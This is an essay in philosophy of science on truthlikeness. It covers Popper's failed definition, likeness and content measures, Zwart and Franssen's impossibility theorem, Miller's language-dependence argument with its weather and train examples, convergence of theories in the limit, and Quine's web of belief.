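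Suppose first that *A* has a true consequence *a* that *B* lacks. Then *A* entails "*a* and *f*", which is false because *f* is false. *B* does not entail "*a* and *f*", because it does not entail *a*. So *A* also has a false consequence that *B* lacks, and *A* cannot gain truth content over *B* without gaining falsity content too.

Suppose that *B* has a false consequence *g* that *A* lacks. The sentence "if *f* then *g*" is true, because in standard logic a conditional with a false first part is true. *B* entails this sentence because it entails *g*. *A* does not, because *A* entails *f* and would then entail *g* as well. So *B* also has a true consequence that *A* lacks, and *A* cannot have less falsity content than *B* without losing truth content.

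*A* can therefore never be nearer the truth than *B*. In the weather example, "hot, rainy and still" contains one error and "cold, dry and still" contains three. Yet Popper's definition does not rank the first theory above the second, because the first has a false consequence, "hot and still", that the second lacks.

A false theory also cannot be nearer the truth than a tautology (a logical truth such as "hot or not hot"), because a tautology has no false consequences and every false theory has some. Zwart and Franssen (2007) note in *An impossibility theorem for verisimilitude* that Popper accepted the result.

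### Truth content alone

One repair is to ignore false consequences and count *A* as nearer the truth than *B* if *A* has all of *B*'s true consequences and other true consequences too. This ranks some false theories, but only by logical strength. Suppose *A* and *B* are false and *A* has all of *B*'s true consequences. Let *b* be any consequence of *B*, true or false, and let *f* again be a false consequence of *A*. "If *f* then *b*" is a true consequence of *B*, so *A* entails it too. Since *A* also entails *f*, it entails *b*. *A* therefore entails everything that *B* entails.

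If truth content measures nearness to the truth, anyone can improve a false theory by adding a claim that does not already follow from it. For example, "there are nine planets, all made of green cheese" would be nearer the truth than "there are nine planets". Critics call this the child's play objection. It is decisive against truth content as a measure of progress, because a scientist who has just learned that a theory is false could bring it nearer the truth without doing another experiment.

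### Comparing sets of worlds

Miller and Theo Kuipers compare theories as sets of possible worlds. The symmetric difference between a theory *A* and a target *T*, (*A* − *T*) ∪ (*T* − *A*), contains the worlds that *A* wrongly allows and those it wrongly rules out. They count *A* as nearer the target than *B* if *A*'s symmetric difference is a proper subset of *B*'s. We can also compare the sizes of the two differences, by counting worlds or by assigning them probabilities.

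If the target is the whole truth, *T* contains only the actual world. A false theory wrongly rules out that world, and every world it allows is wrong. The stronger of two comparable false theories is therefore always nearer the truth, so the child's play objection applies again. Counting the worlds in the difference does not help much. "Hot, rainy and still" and "cold, dry and still" each allow one wrong world and exclude the actual one, so each differs from *T* by two worlds.

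The rule is more useful if the target is the set of possibilities that the laws of nature permit. Suppose the laws permit worlds 1, 2 and 3. A theory that permits 3, 4 and 5 is wrong about 1, 2, 4 and 5, while one that permits 2, 3 and 4 is wrong only about 1 and 4. The second theory is nearer the target, although neither entails the other. With this target, strengthening a theory can make it worse if the stronger theory rules out a world that the laws permit.

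This version still assumes that all mistaken models are equally bad. Kuipers (1992), in *Naive and refined truth approximation*, calls that assumption an idealization and replaces it with a refined definition based on how similar the structures are.

### Counting only relevant consequences

In another response, Gerhard Schurz and Paul Weingartner keep Popper's plan of comparing true and false consequences but count only the relevant ones. "Hot" entails "hot or rainy", but it would equally entail "hot or the moon is green", so "hot or rainy" doesn't count. In the weather language, a relevant consequence is an atom, a negated atom, or a disjunction of these, and no part of it can be replaced arbitrarily while the inference stays valid.

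On their rule, *A* is at least as near the truth as *B* if *A*'s true relevant consequences together entail all of *B*'s, and *B*'s false relevant consequences together entail all of *A*'s. *A* is nearer if *B* is not also at least as near as *A*. This blocks both halves of the Tichý–Miller proof. "*a* and *f*" no longer counts as an extra mistake, because it only joins two consequences already on the list. "If *f* then *g*" is irrelevant because it means "not *f*, or *g*", which follows from *g* whatever we put in place of *f*.

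"Hot, rainy and still" now has two true relevant consequences and one false one, while "cold, dry and still" has three false ones, so the rule correctly ranks the first as nearer the truth. It also ranks "hot and dry" above "dry", and "dry" above "cold and dry".

When Schurz presented the idea in 1986, Niiniluoto, a leading defender of truthlikeness measures, objected that among false theories with no true relevant consequences, truthlikeness always falls as logical strength rises. This is a fault only if a false theory deserves some credit for making a stronger claim. A clearer problem is that on this rule no false theory is nearer the truth than a tautology. Schurz and Weingartner later solved that problem by giving the consequences numerical weights and adding them up, which assumes that there are finitely many consequences.

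Cevolani, Festa and their collaborators use a simpler list of only atoms and negated atoms. A theory that is a conjunction of such sentences is nearer the truth than another if it gets right every atom the other gets right, makes no mistake the other avoids, and does better on at least one atom. This rule does not apply to "hot or rainy", which entails neither atom.

Cevolani and Festa propose to remedy this by counting partial consequences. The theory "hot or rainy" allows three equally probable combinations of heat and rain. It is hot in two of them, so the theory supports "hot" to degree 2/3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the resulting account as virtually identical to one version of the likeness approach, which starts from distances between worlds.

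### Distances between worlds

Niiniluoto dates the likeness approach to 1974, when Risto Hilpinen and Tichý found it independently. Hilpinen assumed only that worlds can be ordered by how much they resemble the actual one. He compared theories by the nearest and farthest worlds they allow. *A* is nearer the truth than *B* if both of *A*'s worlds are at least as near the actual world as *B*'s, and at least one of them is nearer. No false theory is nearer the truth than a tautology on this rule either, because a tautology allows the actual world.

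Tichý defined the distance between two worlds as the number of atoms on which they differ. This is a metric, and it gives the eight weather worlds distances of 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3 from the actual one. But an incomplete theory allows several worlds, and the metric does not determine how to derive the theory's distance from the distances of those worlds.

Tichý and Graham Oddie take the average:

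average distance = total distance of the theory's worlds from the actual world ÷ number of those worlds.

Niiniluoto's min-sum measure instead combines the nearest world with the total. The nearest world shows how close the theory is to being true, and the total grows as the theory allows more worlds, so it penalizes vagueness. He first scales both to run from 0 to 1. In the weather example this means dividing the least distance by 3 and the total by 12:

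min-sum distance = γ × (least distance ÷ 3) + γ′ × (total distance ÷ 12),

where γ and γ′ are weights. In the table both weights are 1/2, and "unscaled" is the simpler version used in the encyclopedia, half the least distance plus half the total.

| Theory | Mistakes in each world it allows | Average | Min-sum, unscaled | Min-sum, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy and windy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
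| Hot and rainy | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Hot | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.17 |
| Hot, rainy and still | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.21 |
| Hot and dry | 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.29 |
| Tautology | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 1.5 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Cold | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 2 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Cold, dry and windy | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.42 |
| Cold and dry | 2, 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.54 |
| Cold, dry and still | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.63 |

The encyclopedia prints averages of 1.3 for "hot" and 1.7 for "cold", but the distances give 1 and 2.

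Both measures put "hot, rainy and still" nearer the truth than a tautology, which is true but says nothing about the weather. A false theory can therefore be nearer the truth than a true one. Average distance puts "cold, dry and windy", which gets two of the three conditions wrong, farther from the truth than the tautology, but the scaled min-sum measure puts it nearer.

They also disagree about some true theories. "Hot or dry" is logically stronger than "hot, dry or windy", so Popper would have put it nearer the truth, and the min-sum measure does too. But the average distance is 1.5 for the stronger theory and 1.43 for the weaker one. The weaker theory's average is lower because it also allows a cold, rainy and windy world, which has only one mistake.

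The min-sum measure has a problem too, because it can count an extra mistake as an improvement. In the unscaled column, "cold, dry and still" is nearer the truth than "cold and dry", even though it adds a third mistake. The scaled column reverses this only because of the weights, and the extra mistake counts as an improvement again whenever γ′ is more than twice γ. Kuipers, in *A coherent trio of, distance and size based, measures*, calls min-sum the most prominent measure and average distance its competitor, and he proposes three measures that combine distance with the size of a theory.

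### The number of planets

The encyclopedia uses the number of planets, 8, to defend averaging against Popper's principle that the stronger of two true theories is nearer the truth. The theories "8, or between 10 and 20", "8, or between 11 and 20", and so on up to "8 or 20" are all true, and each is stronger than the last. Deleting the "8" from each leaves false theories that move steadily away from the truth. It would be odd, the argument goes, if the true theories moved steadily towards it.

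Averaging does not quite fit this argument either. The average distance of the true theories from 8 rises from 6.4 to 8.4, but then falls over the last three steps to 6 for "8 or 20", which is nearer the truth than the first theory in the sequence.

The result also depends on how we measure the distance between numbers. If we subtract, "one planet" is nearer the truth than "sixteen", because it is off by seven rather than eight. Kuipers argues that proportions suit such examples better. He prefers the distance 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger, which he proves is a metric. By this measure, sixteen planets is 0.5 from the truth and one planet is 0.875, while nine is 0.11 and ten billion is almost 1. For theories that allow a range of numbers, he compares five measures, including Niiniluoto's and the average, and finds strengths and weaknesses in all of them.

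### What each account needs

Only some of these accounts need numerical distances between worlds.

| Account | What it uses | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Popper's definition; truth content alone | Inclusion between sets of consequences | A partial ranking |
| Symmetric difference, by inclusion | Inclusion between sets of worlds | A partial ranking |
| Symmetric difference, by size | A measure of the size of sets of worlds | A distance between theories |
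| Relevant consequences, without weights | Logical consequence and a list of atoms | A partial ranking |
| Hilpinen's rule | An ordering of worlds | A partial ranking |
| Average and min-sum | Numerical distances between worlds | A distance from the truth for every theory |

Averaging requires more than an ordering of worlds. "Hot" and "hot, rainy and still" both have an average distance of 1 from the truth. If we increased the distance of every world with two mistakes from 2 to 2.5, the worlds would keep their order, but the average for "hot" would rise to 1.125, putting it farther from the truth than "hot, rainy and still". Counting mistakes also presupposes a choice of atoms, and Miller objected that a different choice can reverse the ranking.

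### Zwart and Franssen's theorem

Credit for content and credit for likeness both seem reasonable, but Zwart and Franssen proved that, under certain conditions, the two cannot be combined fairly. They adapted a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow about combining voters' preferences, replacing the voters with two orderings of theories.

In their content ordering, *A* is at least as good as *B* if every world that *A* allows is either the actual world or one that *B* allows. Their likeness ordering, like Hilpinen's, compares the best and worst worlds that each theory allows. They prove that whenever the two orderings conflict, the theory with more content is false. For example, "cold, dry and still" has more content than "cold", but "cold" has a better best world and an equally bad worst one.

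The combined ranking has to meet four conditions:

- It depends only on how the two orderings rank the theories, and not on what the theories are about.
- If both orderings put *A* above *B*, so does the combined ranking.
- How it ranks *A* and *B* does not depend on any third theory.
- Neither ordering is a dictator, meaning one whose strict preferences the combined ranking always follows.

No combined ranking meets all four conditions. Arrow's proof does not carry over directly, because it assumes that voters can have any combination of preferences, and some combinations of content and likeness never occur. Zwart and Franssen show that enough combinations do occur for the impossibility result to hold.

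The difficulty appears if we declare a tie whenever the orderings conflict. Let *A* allow only the world with all three mistakes. Let *B* allow that world, the actual world and "cold, rainy and windy". Let *C* allow the world with all three mistakes, "cold, rainy and windy" and "cold, rainy and still". From best to worst, the content ordering is *A*, *B*, *C* and the likeness ordering is *B*, *C*, *A*. The orderings conflict over *A* and *B*, and over *A* and *C*, so *B* and *C* each tie with *A*. They must then tie with each other, even though both orderings put *B* above *C*.

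The min-sum measure escapes by breaking the first condition. With equal weights on the scaled distances, it places "cold, dry and still" at 0.63 from the truth, farther than "cold and dry" (0.54) but nearer than "cold, dry or still" (0.67). In both comparisons, "cold, dry and still" has more content and the other theory has more likeness. The measure uses the sizes of the distances, which the content and likeness orderings leave out. In *Content and likeness definitions of truthlikeness*, Niiniluoto reports Zwart's observation that the measure can give either a content ordering or a likeness ordering.

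Zwart and Franssen themselves suggest that which theory is nearer the truth depends on the context. Suppose there are 21 students in a classroom, all of them female. "Twenty students" seems nearer the truth than "nineteen students". But "nineteen students, all female" may be nearer than "twenty students, all male", depending on what we want to know. After his own definition failed, Popper had similarly suggested that the problem might need "a relativization to problems". This is reasonable for someone choosing between theories for a purpose, but less useful to a realist who wants to say that science has come nearer the truth regardless of anyone's purposes.

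The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The compatibility of the approaches* objects that the two orderings are too narrow, because the content ordering excludes Popper's original definition and the likeness ordering excludes Tichý's averaging. Min-sum counts as both a content account and a likeness account if the first only has to put the stronger of two true theories nearer the truth and the second only has to depend on how alike worlds are.

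But the encyclopedia also gives three principles that together allow only averaging, or weighted averaging if worlds have unequal weights. If all of a theory's worlds are at the same distance from the actual one, the theory is at that distance too. Replacing one of its worlds with another at least as near never makes the theory worse. The resulting change in the theory's distance depends only on the distances of the two worlds and the number of worlds in the theory. Min-sum violates the first principle because it gives a theory a greater distance for allowing two equally distant worlds instead of one. Averaging cannot always rank the stronger of two true theories higher unless it ranks every false theory below every true one. The conflict that Zwart and Franssen found therefore remains in a milder form.

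Schurz and Weingartner (2010), in *Zwart and Franssen's impossibility theorem holds*, argue that content and likeness conflict because theories are represented as sets of possible worlds, and that the conflict disappears if we represent a theory by its relevant consequences instead. Their numerical likeness measure provably agrees with their content ordering on every pair of theories that the ordering can compare. How the measure ranks the other pairs still depends on its weights.

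### Languages with infinitely many sentences

A language with three atoms has only finitely many theories, so a sequence of theories can converge on the target only by reaching it. The endless approach to truth that Peirce described requires a richer language. But there is no obvious way to measure the distance between worlds that differ on infinitely many atoms.

Defenders of the likeness approach therefore start from a question. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Extending the likeness approach to first-order and higher-order frameworks* explains, a question divides the worlds into groups, one for each answer, and we can measure distances between answers instead of worlds. For example, "How many planets are there?" puts all worlds with eight planets in one group, however else they differ.

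For first-order logic, Tichý and Niiniluoto took their questions from the work of the Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka. Three properties *F*, *G* and *H* define eight kinds of thing, from those with all three properties to those with none. A constituent is a sentence that specifies, for each kind, whether anything of that kind exists. There are 2⁸ = 256 constituents, one of which is inconsistent because it implies that nothing exists. Niiniluoto's first measure counts the kinds on which two constituents differ.

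This count misses some similarities. Suppose everything has all three properties. The theory that everything lacks only *F* and the theory that everything lacks all three are both at distance 2 from the truth, because each is wrong about two kinds. Tichý instead matched the kinds in one constituent with those in the other and averaged the differences, which gives distances of 1 and 3. His first version violated the triangle inequality, and Oddie repaired it by weighting each kind properly in the matching.

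Hintikka extended constituents to sentences with relations and nested quantifiers. "Everyone loves himself" has depth 1, and "everyone who loves another is loved by the other" has depth 2. Each depth has finitely many constituents, which we can compare as finite trees. Some theories have no finite depth, and for these Oddie and Niiniluoto take the limit of the distances as the depth increases.

Such limits need care. Suppose a language has infinitely many atoms *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃ and so on, all of them true, and the *n*th theory in a sequence contains the first *n* atoms and leaves the rest undecided. Every theory is true, each is stronger than the last, and each atom belongs to every theory from some point on. In the part of the language with only the first *N* atoms, the *n*th theory makes (*N* − *n*)/2 mistakes on average. As a share of *N*, this tends to 1/2 as *N* grows, whatever *n* is,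 so by average distance the sequence never gets nearer the truth.

On the min-sum measure, the distance from the truth tends to 0 as *n* increases. The least distance is 0 because every theory is true, and the scaled total tends to 1/2ⁿ as *N* grows, so the distance from the truth is γ′/2ⁿ.

Suppose instead that the *n*th theory denies all the later atoms rather than leaving them undecided. These theories also converge pointwise on the truth. As *N* grows with *n* fixed, their scaled least distance, (*N* − *n*)/*N*, tends to 1 and their scaled total tends to 0. In this limit, their min-sum distance is γ for every *n*. If we kept *N* fixed and let *n* grow first, all these distances would reach 0. Whether the theories approach the truth depends on which limit we take first, and the measures don't determine which that should be.

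Most scientific theories also use continuous quantities such as mass and temperature, for which Hintikka's method does not give finite lists of constituents. Niiniluoto has measured distances between mathematical functions directly, but nobody has found a good way to extend constituents to functions and properties together. The encyclopedia suggests assuming only a partial ordering of worlds by likeness, then looking for principles that narrow the range of numerical distances compatible with it.

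## Does nearness to the truth depend on the language used?

Any measure that counts a theory's mistakes needs a list of basic statements to check. David Miller showed that a different list can reverse the ranking of two theories, even when both lists can express exactly the same things. Philosophers still disagree about how to answer him. But his argument affects rankings much more than limits, because a sequence of theories that converges pointwise on the truth still does so after a translation like his.

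### Miller's weather example

Suppose again that it is hot, rainy and windy. "Cold, rainy and windy" contains one mistake, and "cold, dry and still" contains three. Miller calls weather "minnesotan" if it is hot if and only if it is rainy, and "arizonan" if it is hot if and only if it is windy. Together with "hot", these new words can describe all eight combinations of heat, rain and wind.

| Theory | Mistakes | The same theory in the new words | Mistakes |
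|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy, windy (the truth) | 0 | Hot, minnesotan, arizonan | 0 |
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | Cold, not minnesotan, not arizonan | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | Cold, minnesotan, not arizonan | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | Cold, minnesotan, arizonan | 1 |

Cold, dry weather is minnesotan because it is neither hot nor rainy. So if we count errors using the new words, "cold, dry and still" is wrong only about heat.

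Logic gives no reason to prefer either vocabulary, even if "minnesotan" seems more complicated than "rainy". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the definitions work just as well in reverse, since weather is rainy exactly when it is both hot and minnesotan or neither. To someone who grew up with the new words, "rainy" would be the complicated idea.

The example also doesn't depend on an unusual choice of words. Suppose a vocabulary consists of three true statements about the weather, in a fixed order, that together distinguish the eight combinations. There are 5,040 such vocabularies, one for each way of matching the seven false combinations with the seven possible patterns of mistakes (7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). "Cold, rainy and windy" has fewer mistakes than "cold, dry and still" in 1,800 of them, more in another 1,800, and the same number in the remaining 1,440.

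### The numerical version

*The accuracy of predictions* (Miller, 1975) made a similar argument about quantities. Suppose *x* and *y* are the velocities of two trains, both in fact standing still. Theory A predicts velocities of 1 and −1, and theory B predicts 2 and 2.

| | *x* | *y* | *x* − *y* | *x* − 0.8*y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Theory A | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Theory B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.4 |

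Theory A is nearer the truth on both *x* and *y*, but theory B is nearer on both *p* = *x* − *y* and *q* = *x* − 0.8*y*. We can recover the velocities from *p* and *q*, since *x* = 5*q* − 4*p* and *y* = 5*q* − 5*p*, so predicting *p* and *q* amounts to predicting *x* and *y*.

Popper gave an example in which each pair of variables is defined from the other by equations of the same form: *p* = *y* − 2*x* and *q* = 2*y* − 3*x*, while *x* = *q* − 2*p* and *y* = 2*q* − 3*p*. *Resolution of the Miller-Popper paradox* (Eyre, 2023) quotes his remark that one is tempted to say that "physics is tottering". Popper thought there were solid reasons to believe it was not, but he knew no general way to avoid the problem.

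Some comparisons are harder to reverse. If theory A predicted 1 and 1 instead, theory B's error would be twice as large on every weighted sum of *x* and *y*, and only a non-linear translation could reverse the ranking. With a single quantity, some comparisons hold even under non-linear translations. For example, nine lies between eight and nine billion, and any continuous rescaling that can be undone keeps it between them.

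Degrees of belief may face the same problem. The philosopher James Joyce argued that they should obey the rules of probability, because any set of degrees that breaks the rules is further from the truth, whatever the truth is, than some set that obeys them. Fitelson (2011), in *Accuracy, Language Dependence and Joyce’s Argument for Probabilism*, considers someone who believes *P* to degree 1/2 and "not *P*" to degree 1/4. If we score truth as 1 and falsehood as 0 and add the squared errors, degrees of 5/8 and 3/8 have a smaller total error whether *P* is true or false. But Fitelson constructs another pair of quantities, interdefinable with the truth-values, and when error is measured on those, the original beliefs have the smaller error in both cases.

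Because his translation is non-linear, one possible reply is to treat degrees of belief as expected values. A person's expected value for a non-linear function of two quantities need not equal that function of the two expected values, so the person can reject the translated estimates. Fitelson notes that Joyce cannot reply this way, because Joyce denies that his estimates are expected values.

### Privileged vocabularies

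Realists can reply that "rainy" picks out a genuine property and "minnesotan" does not, and that only genuine properties count in measuring distance. The philosopher David Armstrong left it to developed science to discover which properties are genuine. On his view, our best guess is that they are the ones named by the basic terms of our best fundamental physics.

This makes it harder to estimate how near a theory is to the truth. Suppose we know only that it is raining. If we count mistakes about temperature, rain and wind, "cold, rainy and windy" must contain one fewer than "cold, dry and windy", because they differ only about rain. If we count in Miller's vocabulary, it may contain one more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that evidence about which properties enter into causal relations might help, because we could then weight each vocabulary by the probability that it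 is the right one.

Peter Gärdenfors proposes that genuine properties are convex, which means that anything between two things with the property also has it. "Minnesotan" fails this test if heat, rain and wind are the dimensions of comparison. "Hot and rainy" and "cold and dry" are both minnesotan, but "hot and dry", which lies between them, is not. But if the dimensions are heat, minnesotan and arizonan, "rainy" fails instead. Gärdenfors's linguistic and empirical evidence for his proposal might show which dimensions people use, but a realist needs to know which ones the world has.

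Physics also has more than one natural vocabulary. Physicists often replace the velocities of two bodies with their relative velocity and the velocity of their center of mass. If the two trains are equally heavy, their center of mass moves at (*x* + *y*)/2. Theory A gets this velocity exactly right but is off by 2 on the relative velocity, and theory B does the reverse. Theory A was clearly closer to the truth when we compared the trains' individual velocities, but in this vocabulary the two theories are tied.

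The appeal to genuine properties is even less help to someone who defines truth as the limit of inquiry. If the final science determines which properties are genuine, we need to know where inquiry ends before we can say how near we are to that end, so we cannot use nearness to define it.

Tichý denied that the two weather languages are translations of each other. He held that a possibility's identity depends partly on its relations to other possibilities. "Hot, rainy and windy" is next to "cold, rainy and windy", since they differ in one condition. Their supposed translations differ in three conditions, so they are not next to each other, and at least one of the translations must be wrong. On this view, Miller compared a different pair of theories in each language.

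Raclavský develops this reply in *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude*. He argues that truthlikeness is relative to a system of concepts, just as the number we give for a length is relative to a system of measurement. Nobody expects a distance of one meter to be one yard as well. But this comparison misses Miller's point, because his translation changes which of two theories is nearer to the truth. Changing from meters to yards multiplies every distance by the same number, so it never changes which of two objects is nearer.

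Raclavský also accepts that no conceptual system is privileged. It follows that one team of weather researchers could be close to the truth while another team that conjectures "cold, not minnesotan and not arizonan" in the same circumstances is far from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as worrying, and adds that classical mechanics can use either mass and position or mass and momentum as its basic concepts. On Tichý's view, the two formulations would not be versions of one theory.

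In *Through a Glass Darkly*, a rejoinder to Raclavský, Miller and Taliga give an example from mathematics. The theory of partial orderings can take either "less than" or "less than or equal to" as its basic term, and the two versions are well known to be interchangeable. Rescuing a measure of truthlikeness is not a good enough reason to insist that they are different theories.

### Interests and instruments

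We may not need a privileged vocabulary to choose between theories if we have a particular question in mind. Theory A is better for predicting where each train will be in an hour, while theory B is better for predicting how far apart they will be, because it gets their relative velocity right.

These judgments do not conflict. As Fitelson notes, if a single language contains both pairs of quantities, the ranking depends on which quantities we choose, not on the language. "Theory A is more accurate about *x* and *y*" is true in any vocabulary that can express it. Someone who prefers *p* and *q* can translate it as a claim about 5*q* − 4*p* and 5*q* − 5*p*. Miller's argument therefore does not undermine ordinary claims about accuracy that name the quantities, but it does undermine the claim that theory A is simply nearer the truth.

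Eyre thinks that accounting for measurement uncertainty solves the problem. An error of 0.2 matters more if our instruments are accurate to within 0.01 than if they are accurate only to within 1. He therefore gives each gap between prediction and observation less weight when the uncertainty is greater, and he also accounts for correlations between errors.

Translating the predictions then translates the uncertainties too. If the errors in measuring *x* and *y* are independent, the errors in *p* and *q* are correlated, because we calculate both from the same measurements. Eyre proves that for linear translations and normally distributed (bell-shaped) errors, the weighted gap is the same in both vocabularies.

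In Popper's example, the observed values are *x* = 0 and *y* = 1. One theory predicts *x* = 0.1 and *y* = 1, and the other predicts *x* = 0.15 and *y* = 1.225. If the predictions are exact and the measurement errors in *x* and *y* are independent and equally large, the second theory's penalty is about 7.3 times the first's, whichever pair of quantities we use.

With the trains, the same assumptions make theory B's penalty four times theory A's. But if our instruments measure *x* − *y* and *x* − 0.8*y* directly, with independent and equally large errors, theory A's penalty is about 45 times theory B's. The ranking now depends on the instruments instead of the language. This is reasonable if we want to know how well a theory fits our observations, which is Eyre's main concern. It is less reasonable for nearness to the truth, because changing the instruments does not bring a theory nearer the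 truth.

Eyre concedes that the ranking fails if observations and predictions are both exact, but he considers this case irrelevant to science, where there is always some uncertainty. Eyre (2024), *Corroboration and uncertainty*, applies the same approach to the weather example.

### Comparisons that every translation preserves

Perhaps we should only trust comparisons that no translation can reverse, such as comparisons of logical strength. If one theory entails another, it still does so in any equivalent vocabulary. But no such comparison can rank "cold, rainy and windy" above "cold, dry and still". Miller's translation swaps the two theories' patterns of mistakes while leaving the truth unchanged, so a ranking that used only logic and the truth would have to treat them alike.

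The same argument works for any two false theories that allow the same number of combinations. An invariant ranking of theories in the weather language can therefore depend only on a theory's strength and whether it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to any account with this result because it would put "there are ten planets" and "there are ten billion planets" equally far from the truth, since they are roughly equally strong.

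Barnes (1990), in *The language dependence of accuracy*, accepts that the accuracy of false quantitative theories depends on language and instead compares theories by the knowledge they embody. How much knowledge a theory embodies depends mainly on whether the measurement procedure behind it was sound. Restating a result in another language does not change how sound the measurement was, so the comparison stays the same when the theories are translated.

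Barnes gives a good account of one kind of scientific progress, but it is not an account of nearness to the truth. A lucky guess may be very accurate without being knowledge, and a careful measurement may lead to a less accurate theory.

Miller concluded that no false theory can be closer to the truth than another. He reasoned that since truth does not depend on the language we use, nearness to the truth should not either. If nearness may depend only on logic and on which sentences are true, he is right about theories of equal strength, including all the false theories in the weather table. But we can compare theories if we add a list of quantities, a purpose or a set of genuine properties. Realists who claim that science gets nearer the truth then have to defend what they add.

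### Why limits survive

Limits are much less sensitive to the choice of vocabulary. Suppose theory A is the first in a sequence whose *n*th member predicts *x* = 1/*n* and *y* = −1/*n*, and theory B is the first in a sequence whose *n*th member predicts *x* = 2/*n* and *y* = 2/*n*. At every stage, A's sequence is nearer the truth on *x* and *y*, and B's is nearer on *p* = *x* − *y* and *q* = *x* − 0.8*y*. Yet both sequences tend to the truth in both vocabularies. If *x* and *y* are within ε of 0, then *p* and *q* are within 2ε of 0. If *p* and *q* are within ε of 0, then *x* and *y* are within 10ε of 0.

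The weather example works in the same way if we extend it to infinitely many days, all of them hot, rainy and windy. Suppose *Aₙ* and *Cₙ* are both right about every day except day *n*, which *Aₙ* describes as cold, rainy and windy, and *Cₙ* as cold, dry and still. *Aₙ* makes one mistake and *Cₙ* makes three, but if we use "minnesotan" and "arizonan" for each day, *Aₙ* makes three and *Cₙ* makes one. Any sentence mentions only finitely many days, so both theories are right about it once *n* is greater than the number of the last day it mentions. Both sequences therefore converge pointwise on the truth in either vocabulary.

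We can combine them into the sequence *C*₁, *A*₂, *C*₃, *A*₄ and so on. Every step that reduces the number of mistakes in one vocabulary increases the number in the other, but the sequence has the same limit in both.

There is a general reason for this. Suppose a translation replaces each atomic sentence with a sentence of another language, preserves logical consequence, and can be undone, so that translating a sentence there and back gives an equivalent sentence. If the old theories converge pointwise, then for any sentence of the new language, they agree with their limit about its translation into the old language from some stage on. The translated theories then agree with the translated limit about the new-language sentence from the same stage on. The argument works in the other direction too, so a sequence converges in one language exactly when its translation converges in the other.

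Mormann had already found the topology this argument requires. He treats logically equivalent sentences as one item, orders these items by logical consequence, and builds his topology on theories from that order alone. Any reversible translation that preserves the order therefore preserves the topology. He credits Brink, Pretorius and Vermeulen with using the same space in 1992 to order theories by nearness to the truth without a metric.

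Mormann also proves that if a language has only countably many sentences, there is a metric that fits both the topology and the order. With such a metric, if *A* entails *B* and *B* entails *C*, the distance from *A* to *C* is the sum of the distances from *A* to *B* and from *B* to *C*. All such metrics put the stronger of two true theories nearer the truth, because the whole truth entails both. But many metrics meet this condition, and they need not agree about false theories. Mormann compares this with Henri Poincaré's view that the topology of physical space is given a priori, while its metric is conventional.

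Some kinds of convergence depend on the vocabulary. Take again the true atoms *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃, … and the theory that is wrong only about *p*₁, whose share of mistakes is 0. Let *q*₁ be *p*₁, and let each later *qₙ* be "*p*₁ if and only if *pₙ*". The theory is wrong about every *q*, so its share of mistakes is now 1. If we measure convergence by the share of mistakes, a person who never gives up this theory has converged on the truth in the *p* vocabulary but is as far from it as possible in the *q* vocabulary.

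Translation also preserves the discrete and trivial topologies, so this test alone does not single out pointwise convergence. A better reason to choose pointwise convergence is that, on Legg's reading, it gives Peirce all he needs.

The result also requires both languages to have the same expressive power. In the earlier example of the electrically neutral objects, the theories converge on the truth in a language that can state only the instances, but not once we add "all" and "some". New scientific theories often enlarge the vocabulary in this way or more drastically.

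For quantities, the translation must also be continuous in both directions. Suppose we call the number 0 "1", call the number 1 "0", and leave every other name alone. We can undo this relabeling, but it doesn't preserve limits. The terms of the sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on keep their names, so judged by those names they still approach "0", which now refers to the number 1 instead of the sequence's old limit.

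Even when a limit does survive, we can't infer anything from it about progress at a given moment, because we could replace the first million theories in a convergent sequence with any others, however bad, without changing the limit.

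## Can holism or scientific practice define "nearer than"?

Logic and the facts alone do not rank false theories by nearness to the truth, so a definition of "nearer than" has to draw on something else. Creath (1998), in *Quine and the limit assumption in Peirce's theory of truth*, argues that Quine's own epistemology can supply the definition he found missing. If so, we must either reject that epistemology or accept that Peirce's theory of truth is partly vindicated. It could not be fully vindicated, because Quine also objected that many theories might be equally good and better than all others.

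Quine's epistemology offers at least two candidates for defining "nearer than". One is his rule for revising theories, which compares revisions by how much they disturb the theory we hold now. But this measures distance from our current theory, and convergence requires a measure of distance from the limit. The other is his account of how theories imply observations, which compares theories only by what they predict. Peirce's defenders have also looked for a definition in scientific practice.

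### The web of belief

Quine compared our beliefs to a web that touches experience only at its edges. Observation sentences such as "It's raining" are at the edges, and speakers of the language can agree on them outright when they witness the occasion. Theoretical physics, mathematics and logic are nearer the center. When a prediction fails, we have to change something in the web, but experience does not determine what. Quine's "maxim of minimum mutilation" is to make the change that disturbs the system least.

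In *Pursuit of truth*, Quine (1992) imagines mineralogists who find an unfamiliar crystal and call it litholite. One of them guesses its chemical composition. Together with accepted chemistry, the guess implies that litholite gives off hydrogen sulfide when heated above 180°C. If they heat a piece and smell nothing, they could blame the guess, the thermometer or the chemistry. Quine's mineralogists abandon the guess, because rejecting the chemistry would upset beliefs about many other substances.

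Carlson (2015), in *Logic and the Structure of the Web of Belief*, shows that Quine did not mean by a "central" belief one that people are unlikely to give up. People are also reluctant to give up observation sentences, which are at the edge, because without them the system would lose its empirical content.

Generality alone does not make a belief central either. Someone who rejects the law that every statement is either true or false can still accept "Tom is tall or Tom is not tall" because Tom is tall. On Carlson's reading, laws of logic are central because the rest of the theory depends on them. We use them to draw conclusions and to connect theory with observation. A person could drop such a law and keep everything else without contradiction, but would no longer understand why the rest was true.

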